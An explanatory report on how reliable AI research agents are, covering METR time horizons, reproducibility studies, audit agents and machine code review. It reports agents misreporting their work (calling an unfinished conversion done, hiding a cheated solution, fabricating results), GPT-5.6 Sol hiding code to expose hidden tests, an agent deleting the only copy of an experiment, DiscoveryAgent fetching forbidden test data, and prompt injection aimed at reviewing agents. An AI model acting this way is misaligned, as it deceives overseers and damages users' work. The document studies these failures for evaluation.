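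In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

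Agents repeatedly failed to report problems clearly. One ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported that the task was done. Another built a set of questions that were supposed to need several steps of reasoning, but the questions themselves contained an intermediate answer. It showed the user a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. In a third case, the same user asked a model to merge several solutions to a problem. The model knew that one had got its high score by blatant cheating but didn't clearly say so, and he wasted time on the merged version.

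Greenblatt hasn't seen a clear-cut case of Anthropic's models telling a direct and obviously intentional lie. The closest case was an agent that could stop only after stating that it had gone through a whole checklist, and sometimes said so when it hadn't. He doubts that the models are deliberately planning to deceive. He guesses that training on hard-to-grade tasks rewards work that looks successful, so models learn habits that make their work look good.

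His examples are detailed, but they can't show how common the behaviour is. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their ability, and says this probably makes the problems more frequent. He saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of task, though he isn't sure how widely this applies. He also often finds it hard to tell whether a model was misleading him or had made a mistake.

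Anthropic gives a more favourable account in its system card for Mythos Preview, calling the model its best-aligned yet on essentially every dimension the company can measure. Greenblatt replies that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were also reassuring, and that a company can improve its scores on known tests without fixing the same behaviour elsewhere. He hadn't used Mythos, but guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better.

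Some people told Greenblatt that Codex oversells less than Claude but is weaker on loosely specified work. The 117-paper study's results are consistent with this. Codex's papers had by far the fewest mismatches, and Claude Code's scored highest for novelty and significance.

One reader of the post thought it was too generous, and that the simplest explanation is that models do whatever training would have rewarded, without any half-conscious habits. Another argued that overselling is the less dangerous problem because users notice it and complain. If developers fix it, this reader said, models might honestly believe in solutions that look right to everyone but are wrong.

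Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks that are comparably hard for the models of that time, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. He thinks it will very likely persist where even human experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

### Honest negative results

By contrast, the team behind the Princeton-led shadow evaluations found in its audit that the agents' papers reported disappointing results honestly. In the 117-paper study, at least nine titles also announce a negative result, including five from Codex and three from Claude Code. Zhang and Wang's team complain that the AI reviewers gave papers credit for this honesty, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength.

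These findings are compatible, because an agent can be honest about whether its idea worked but careless or misleading about the details. For example, the detector agent in the shadow evaluations reported its failures correctly but drew far too broad a conclusion from them. Comparing its numbers with its logs would not have revealed the problem.

The conditions were also very different. The agents in the shadow evaluations used a newer model, had six days each, and were told to double-check their subagents' work. Claude Code had an average of 13 hours for each of its 39 papers. Zhang and Wang's team suspect that agents inflate their claims when an experiment turns out weak. More time, a better model or the instruction to double-check could each explain the better conduct, but neither study varied them separately.

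## How often long runs succeed

Unlike a demonstration, the 117-paper study counted every paper its agents wrote, good or bad. An agent's reliability is the share of repeated runs at the same task that succeed. Its best result over many runs shows only what it can sometimes do. An agent that succeeds in one run out of 20 may have the same best result as one that succeeds in 19.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

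The best-known measure of reliability on long tasks is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent makes six attempts at every task, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

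METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out as h / 4^(1/b).

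In 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58, and these two points determine the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Implied chance of success |
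|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 4 hours 49 minutes. The same agent would fail almost three in ten one-hour tasks and complete more than four in ten that take a full working day. The curve would also put the agent's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which suggests it is unreliable when extended that far. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

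A five-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take METR's human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals start without knowing the project, so someone who already works on it would usually need less time.

Greenblatt's estimates raised the question of whether failures are random or tied to particular tasks. METR has data on this for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Running it repeatedly on these tasks would therefore raise the share it solves from about half to about two-thirds, but probably not much further.

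Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that 50% is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph based on it "does not address reliable performance". METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which suggests that reliability on tasks of a given length is improving too. But the current level of reliability matters too. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful if a test catches every failure, and nearly useless if someone has to spend hours checking each result.

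### Readings for 2026 models

METR's method needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and few of METR's tasks are still too hard for the best models. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even that set as "nearly saturated". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying of such figures, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

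In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. As Every's *The fallacy of the 16 hour agent* points out, the model's 80% horizon was only a little over three hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

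| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

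METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If this is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, the models are expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length, which is far too often for anyone to hand over a week's work without checking the result.

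The update also includes tasks with no clear right answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's estimated success rates on its own researchers' tasks are much lower than these horizons suggest. In addition to its 46% estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks, the company estimates that agents working alone in October succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers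 chose to delegate.

These two October figures are enough for a rough METR-style curve. If we treat the tasks as three and six hours long, the 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes. Technology writer Ramez Naam reaches almost the same answer in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer.

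Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. OpenAI presumably estimates how long its own researchers would need, while METR times people who have never seen the project. Naam reports estimates that experts may be up to ten times faster than such newcomers. If that is right, agents' weaker performance on messy real work accounts for only the remaining factor of three or four. Naam's title is therefore too strong, since the benchmark measures something real, though under conditions that seldom hold inside a company. But a manager who takes "one week" to describe what agents can do in an established code base will be badly wrong.

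### The same research task, several times

Few studies of research agents repeat their runs enough to measure reliability, and some older ones measured it on models now far behind. *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2025) tested agents on experiments taken from published papers. Scores on single aspects, such as design or implementation, sometimes reached 20–35%, but agents got the complete experiment right only 0.5% of the time. We would expect such a drop when every part has to be right. If an experiment had four independent parts and an agent got each right 30% of the time, all four would be right in 0.8% of runs. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 0.5% is a poor guide to current agents.

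*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested newer models in February 2026. It used five papers that leading conferences had singled out for praise in 2025. It kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and rival methods, but removed the method the paper proposed. The agent had to invent a method that beat the rivals. The agent ran on GPT-5 and made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

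The agent beat the strongest competing method in one run out of 15, which is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 32%. It completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks, such as testing its method on another dataset. Giving the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results.

The one successful run also beat the method in the original paper, a Spotlight at the conference ICML, but only when Garikaparthi and colleagues averaged the agent's relative scores on two versions of the paper's main measure. The task was to explain the predictions of models that analyse time series. The agent scored 0.589 on the first version, well above the paper's 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the 0.573 of the strongest rival.

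In another task, a model had to learn new categories of image without forgetting the old ones. The agent's methods averaged 31% accuracy over three runs, and the best run reached 80%. Both figures are below the 87% achieved by a rival method that was already in the agent's folder.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the idea behind each missing method, which should have helped a lot if agents mainly lack good ideas. The hinted runs still fell short of the published results on every paper. The average relative score rose from 0.39 to 0.53, so the hints may have helped somewhat, but one hinted run per paper isn't enough to be sure. On one paper, the agent understood the idea and planned it correctly, but the component meant to generate training data never produced any, and the final score was under 2% of the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude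 that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite with a newer model.

Two commercial agents completed somewhat more of the sub-tasks, 43% for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and 63% for Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, but neither matched the published result on any of the five papers.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from June and July 2026, in which seven models attempted 36 tasks three times each, for a total of 756 runs. In every task, the agent starts with something that works, such as a slow GPU program, and tries to improve it. An automated grader scores the result from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, but the range narrowed to 0.67 to 0.79 when only the best of each three runs was counted. The weaker models could often produce a good solution but failed to repeat it. GPT-5.5 and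 Kimi-K2.7-Code gave steadier results in their makers' own scaffolds than in the shared one, but their best scores were not noticeably higher.

For tasks like these, inconsistency between runs may not matter much. A run by Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 and scored 0.739 on average. Three runs by GPT-5.5 cost about $50 in total, and the best of them scored 0.772 on average. The cheaper option is better here because the grader can pick out the best run automatically, but it wouldn't be if a researcher had to read three sets of code and decide which to trust. The agents mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Of the 252 best solutions, Li, Yang and colleagues counted three as genuinely new approaches.

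### Where the runs go wrong

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the moment when runs fail. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through its command line, or analysed biological data. Two people went through each run to find the first mistake, defined as a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any solution. Reading an unneeded file, for example, wouldn't count.

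After its first mistake, an agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. The most common errors were invalid actions, such as commands that don't work, but these mostly resulted from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that led to others were usually in reasoning or planning.

A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The repair calculation behind Greenblatt's view instead treated steps as independent. However, the figure partly reflects task difficulty. Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, so mistakes would cluster in the same runs even if none of them caused the next.

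Recovery depended on the feedback an agent got. Agents repairing software often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because a failing test or error message revealed them. Agents working at the command line more often knew that something was wrong but stayed stuck. The choice of scaffold made little difference. These results support Greenblatt's emphasis on checks that are easy to run, but they also suggest that correction came more from the agents' environment than from the agents themselves.

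Some runs that counted as successes did serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the build and passed the test. Another passed by making up a result it should have calculated. A success rate based only on the final test would include both runs.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using Karpathy's autoresearch method at Amazon. It covers more than 220 experiments on two systems that help recommend books. In the first system, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so failures were expensive. Crashes and similar faults spoiled 18% of these experiments. In the second system's worst run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the scoring program ran out of time, and the failures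 would have continued if a person hadn't stepped in.

The agents also forgot what they had learned. Their instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and shouldn't be tested again, but they tested it at least six times, each time claiming that the situation was now different. They kept making tiny changes to designs that had stopped improving, and they started 15-hour experiments as readily as 30-minute ones.

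Even so, the project produced large gains. In the first system, the six books suggested for a purchase included the next book the customer bought about 6.9% of the time. That is 1.82 times the 3.79% rate of a version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning by hand. The loop could fail often and still improve the system because it kept only the changes that raised the score on held-out data.

The second system's headline gain, a 2.1-fold improvement in how well it grouped similar books, is harder to interpret. The agents had found they could raise this score by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, many with only one book. Chandran and colleagues added limits and further measures to prevent this, but none of the system's 15 runs met all three of their criteria at once.

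### How selection misleads

Suppose an agent succeeds 5% of the time and its makers try it 40 times. They should expect about two successes. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, when each succeeds with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so the chance that they have something to announce is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The successful run may be completely genuine. It is also what they would most likely have to show if the agent succeeded half the time, so the announcement alone barely helps a reader tell the two agents apart.

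| Success per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% |
| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at one research question may be much alike. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared more than 20 runs on the image-learning task and found that all of them used the same basic recipe under different names. An agent's makers can avoid this repetition by trying 40 different questions and announcing the one that worked, but that misleads readers just as much about how the agent will do on the next question.

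Picking the best of many results can also make luck look like a discovery. METR asked six models to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with high uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, including the cost of time spent on failed ideas. Including those failures makes the comparison fairer than comparing an agent's best run with a researcher's average week.

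Running an agent many times makes sense when there is a reliable way to choose among the results. Without one, most of the accepted results can be wrong when success rates are low. If a reviewer accepts both good results from the 40 attempts but also 10% of the 38 bad ones, about four of the six accepted results will be wrong. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes and used it to choose among an agent's runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data.

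## Whether machine review and iteration can close the gap

People found many of the faults described so far by reading code, but agents now write code faster than people can read it. An obvious remedy is to have other agents review the code and send faulty work back for another attempt.

### The case against human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. Teams review code to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the program is changing, and he believes agents can now do all four more cheaply. An agent can read the full file, its tests and its history, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also fix a problem it finds and test the fix straight away. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and those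 who submit changes often wait more than a day for comments.

Many companies have agents write the code and people approve it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. Agents' mistakes are often subtle and surrounded by plausible code, so he expects tired reviewers to approve anything that looks right and passes the tests. Reviewers also have less time for each change as agents write more code. He would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is unsure or the risk is high. People would still decide on new architecture, on regulated code that needs a legally accountable person, and on changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agent.

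Two other points support his view. The agents in METR's study could not revise their patches in response to comments. Verbose code and ignored conventions may also matter less if agents do the maintenance, so standards could change. But agents maintained Anthropic's C compiler, and their changes still often broke working code late in the project.

### How strong the evidence is

Monperrus did no new experiments. His main evidence that agents are capable enough is SWE-bench, where he says the best ones resolve more than 80% of issues. But that score counts patches that pass tests, and METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of those, so the score can't show that maintainers are unnecessary.

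His evidence about reviewing comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. In one, a model's comments were at least comparable to trained reviewers' on a significant part of the test set. Today's agents are presumably much better, but we can't tell from these papers how much better.

He also cites a 2015 Microsoft paper, which concluded that human code reviews don't find deep bugs and mainly help with maintainability and sharing knowledge. But an agent that matches human reviewers might then miss deep bugs too. METR's maintainers did better than that finding suggests, since they rejected some patches that had passed the tests without fixing the problem.

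Monperrus accepts that an agent may approve a bad change without showing any doubt. His remedy is to require several independent agents to agree. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2³ = 0.8%

If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, and half of those misses are blind spots that all the reviewers share, at least 10% of defects will get through, however many similar reviewers a company adds. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 30% of sound changes, independently of one another, all three will approve a sound change only 34% of the time.

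He suggests reducing shared blind spots by using different models, and specialised ones for security. He concedes that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in submitted code to make the reviewing agent approve it.

### Audit agents and altered claims

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as reviewers of computational research. In each round, a scientist chooses or edits a hypothesis, or lets the system pick one, and agents test it. The system saves every query, report and version of the code. An audit agent that takes no part in the research can search these records, answer questions about them and rerun analyses.

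In the first trial, the team took 50 claims from each of three systems' reports on classifying variable stars, which change in brightness. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, a rival called Kosmos, and a coding agent running in a loop. The team altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better and asked an auditor to find them, repeating this with five different selections. It scored the auditor with a standard measure,

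F1 = 2C / (2C + F + M)

where C is the number of altered claims the auditor caught, F the number of sound claims it wrongly flagged, and M the number of altered claims it missed. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that simply flags all 50 claims scores 0.67.

With DiscoveryAgent's full records, an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.965, which corresponds to about one miss and one false alarm per 50 claims. When the same auditor saw only the report, its average fell to 0.268, which means it caught at most about eight of the 25 altered claims.

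Auditors did worse with the other systems' records, which were harder to search. In Kosmos's report, the team had changed the stated share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent's report had originally included a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The team removed the warning, and none of the three auditors noticed. Auditors can catch a wrong number by finding the conflicting number in the records, but they may have to work out for themselves that a warning is missing.

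Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial tested whether claims matched the records, not whether the research was correct. If the agents had used a bad method and reported it accurately, the claim would have counted as sound.

### Human reviewers with and without an audit agent

The team then planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Eight people had up to an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

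| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error in total. Queen and colleagues say the four with it found 14 times as many, but that ratio depends heavily on the one error the first group found, and the sample is very small. Participants also had only an hour, and a colleague with a week to check a large research codebase by hand might do much better. The second group also had fuller records, and the trial doesn't separate their effect from the agent's.

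The planted errors misrepresented what was in the code or logs, so an agent that can search both is well placed to find them. The second group's other 19 findings could be real flaws or false alarms. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer challenged it with evidence from a figure. The agent then withdrew the claim, acknowledging that the paper was measuring different quantities.

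An audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. While building the protein model, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, against its instructions. The auditor traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round when it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. Kosmos had also retrieved answers to the same benchmark from the internet, so the team excluded it from that comparison. The auditor's finding is better evidence of practical value than the tests with planted errors, because the leak could have invalidated the team's own result.

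### What the agent referees of 936 papers caught

The 12-week alphaXiv experiment tested machine review on a much larger scale. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports that 35 laboratories set the topics and budgets, and that their agents were supposed to do all the coding, debugging and editing. The agents shared their code and data and reviewed one another's work. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the results haven't yet been peer reviewed, and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

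The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this would help expose a paper that reports 87 benchmarks when its files cover only 20, but it wouldn't have caught Sakana's false speed-ups, because the measurements themselves were wrong.

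One laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. These versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one, so an editor who relied on their objections would have learned almost nothing about which drafts were broken.

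Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked its results by looking up the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

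A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees had therefore labelled nearly a quarter of the decisive criticisms as minor. These figures count criticisms, not papers, so they don't show how many papers were wrong. They suggest that text-only referees are useful for proposing checks, but somebody has to run the checks to find out which ones matter.

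Many of the agents used the same families of models, about two-thirds of them Claude, and Maier writes that they shared blind spots. The same weakness would limit Monperrus's panels of reviewers. Text-only judges had a more basic problem, as all 21 set-ups the study tested failed a simple check involving scrambled text.

That also casts doubt on the blind comparison in which agents' papers scored higher for rigour than human ones, because its two judges read only the text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

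The agents also interpreted results poorly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Suppose an experiment finds that a new method raises accuracy by 3 points, with a margin of error of 5. The result isn't significant, but a true gain of 6 points is still quite possible. An agent could copy every number correctly from the ledger and still draw the wrong conclusion. In another case, limits on the agents' access to a model caused thousands of errors, which the agents plotted and described as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

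### What running and revising code fixes

In the economics benchmark that Singh and colleagues cite, running and revising code removed about six-sevenths of agents' failures, leaving three silent ones per 100 tasks. If a research project contains 20 tasks of similar difficulty and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one silent error is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

Real projects will differ from the benchmark, but a 3% failure rate is less reassuring when one result depends on many steps.

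Singh and colleagues' team at the World Bank has built a reusable set of instructions for an agent that reviews research code. The instructions contain more than 60 checks, some drawn from the checklists staff used to review each other's work. The team prefers this to simply asking an agent to "review my code", because the results then vary with the model, the errors it looks for and the depth of the review.

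The team tested the agent on a small artificial package with three planted errors. One program matched records using identification numbers that weren't unique, another kept only the first record with each number, and a comment described a different way of calculating uncertainty from the one in the code. The agent found all three, along with a file path that would work only on one computer. This is encouraging, but the team wrote both the checklist and the test, and three errors are too few to estimate how often the agent would miss one.

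The agent reads only the code and documentation. It doesn't run programs or open the data, so it can warn that deleting duplicates is dangerous but can't see whether two households received the same number by mistake. It sorts its findings by whether an agent could fix them. It can make mechanical repairs once a researcher approves them, but some repairs require extra information. The researcher decides matters such as whom to include in the sample or which model to use.

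*HydroMind* (2026) tested another way to improve agents' work, by changing the procedure before the results came in. The same language model studied four questions about river and rainfall models under three set-ups and submitted 84 claims in total.

| Set-up | Claims that failed a recheck | Claims with statistical support from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| General scaffold | 30% | 48% |
| With specialised modelling tools | 20% | 53% |
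| With tools and a research procedure | 5% | 83% |

With the general scaffold, all the claims that failed presented a difference as definite when it could have been random variation. The tools recorded the code and settings behind every claim, but the share of claims with statistical support barely changed. The bigger improvement came when the agent also had to write down, before seeing the final results, what would count as a real difference. This rule targets the same habit that makes agents exaggerate weak results. Each percentage comes from only part of the 84 claims, so 5% is a handful at most, and the experiment covers one model in one field. Still, the rule takes almost no effort to adopt and seems to have prevented mistakes that better records alone did not.

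Feedback also helps only if the agent acts on it. In the Princeton-led shadow evaluations, agents largely failed to act on serious criticisms, and R&D World reports that they gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewing tool.

### Longer queues in companies

Some evidence supports Monperrus's prediction that review would become a bottleneck. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) summarises a Harvard working paper on more than 725,000 workers at over 700 companies, with data up to August 2026. At firms using coding agents, the amount of code rose by up to 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, while the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%.

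Cross calls this a 49% increase in review time, but it includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent 49% longer reading each change. A rule from the study of queues helps to show what the figures imply. In a stable system, the average number of items waiting is

L = λ × W

where λ is the rate at which items arrive and W is how long each one stays. If pull requests arrive 1.23 times as fast and stay open 1.49 times as long, about 1.83 times as many will be open at any moment. This is only a rough estimate, because some pull requests never merge and a growing backlog isn't stable. But it shows how a moderate rise in output can nearly double the number of unfinished changes. Some teams sent all their approvals through one senior engineer, which would make the problem worse.

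Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. This counts against Monperrus's claim that human review of agents' code becomes a rubber stamp, although some of the requests may have come from automated reviewers. Requests may have increased because the code was worse, the changes were larger, or reviewers were more careful with code they knew came from an agent.

None of Cross's figures measures quality directly. Researchers would need to count the defects that reached users, and preferably compare similar changes with and without human approval. The firms didn't see a comparable rise in completed work items or shipped work. This suggests that counting code overstates the benefit, but it doesn't show whether slow review, faulty code or something else limited the increase.

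### Which defects get through

Machine review works best when the reviewer can compare a claim with something definite, such as a file, a line of code or a rule on a checklist, and is weaker when the reviewer has to know what the work was for.

| Defect | What machine review can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Number that differs from the results | Usually find it, given searchable records | True values hidden in scattered files |
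| Code that doesn't do what the paper describes | Often find it by reading the code | Errors that several models overlook |
| Leaked test data | Trace it through the logs | Leaks that left no record |
| Crash or failed test | Find it and often fix it | Wrong results that cause no error |
| Doubtful choice in the analysis | Flag it for a person | Choices that depend on facts outside the files |
| Overstated conclusion | Prevent some with criteria set in advance | Misleading interpretations of correct numbers |

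Some errors take knowledge of the subject to spot, such as one in DiscoveryAgent's genetics project. The agents grouped paralogs, genes that arose when an older gene was copied, by the first letters of their names. This put all genes starting with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated. The code ran and the report could accurately describe its results, but the grouping made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit exposed the mistake. The agents also reported that a certain class of genes was unusually suitable as drug targets. Part of that effect disappeared when the team used audit agents to repeat the analysis and account for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene.

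Audit agents can therefore help find deep errors as well as wrong numbers. But in that project, an expert directed the research and the team decided which claims to examine. The biologist compared working with DiscoveryAgent to supervising a new graduate student, and an economist on another project had to keep steering it away from claims about cause and effect. These accounts don't show whether an auditor working alone would have come up with the same checks.

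Correcting papers also doesn't make them more important. The alphaXiv study compared its agents' 125 main papers on continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a way of posing the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The human papers also more often proposed a fix and beat the strongest existing method (76% compared with 11%). The comparison favours people, because conferences had already filtered their papers, but these differences are much larger than the small gap in the AI judges' novelty scores.

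More feedback between agents may narrow their search for ideas. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that even after the agents' reviews, people still had to go through the papers and decide which results deserved attention.

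## How to assess a claim of automated research

Most people who hear that an agent has automated some piece of research will never read its code, but they can still find out how the claim was tested. The test method limits what the result can show. Kirgis and colleagues sort earlier tests into two groups. In one, an automated grader scores the agent on a fixed metric. In the other, the agent's papers go to blind peer review, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues add a third design, the shadow evaluation, in which experts who have worked on the same question grade the result.

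| | Fixed metric | Blind peer review | Experts who know the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Gains on a number chosen beforehand | Whether a paper persuades a few reviewers | Whether the work makes progress on that question |
| What it misses | Choice of question, quality of code | Faults in code and data | How agents do on other questions |
| Main cost | Computing | Unpaid reviewers' time | Days of expert time per paper |
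| How to game it | Train on similar tasks or exploit the grader | Submit many papers and announce the acceptances | Pick a convenient question or friendly experts |

An evaluation with a fixed metric is the easiest of these to repeat. The 36-task comparison by Li and colleagues used about $100,000 of model time, and anyone with that budget could rerun it. But models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working code (0.958 versus 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from changes that made things worse (0.920 versus 0.858).

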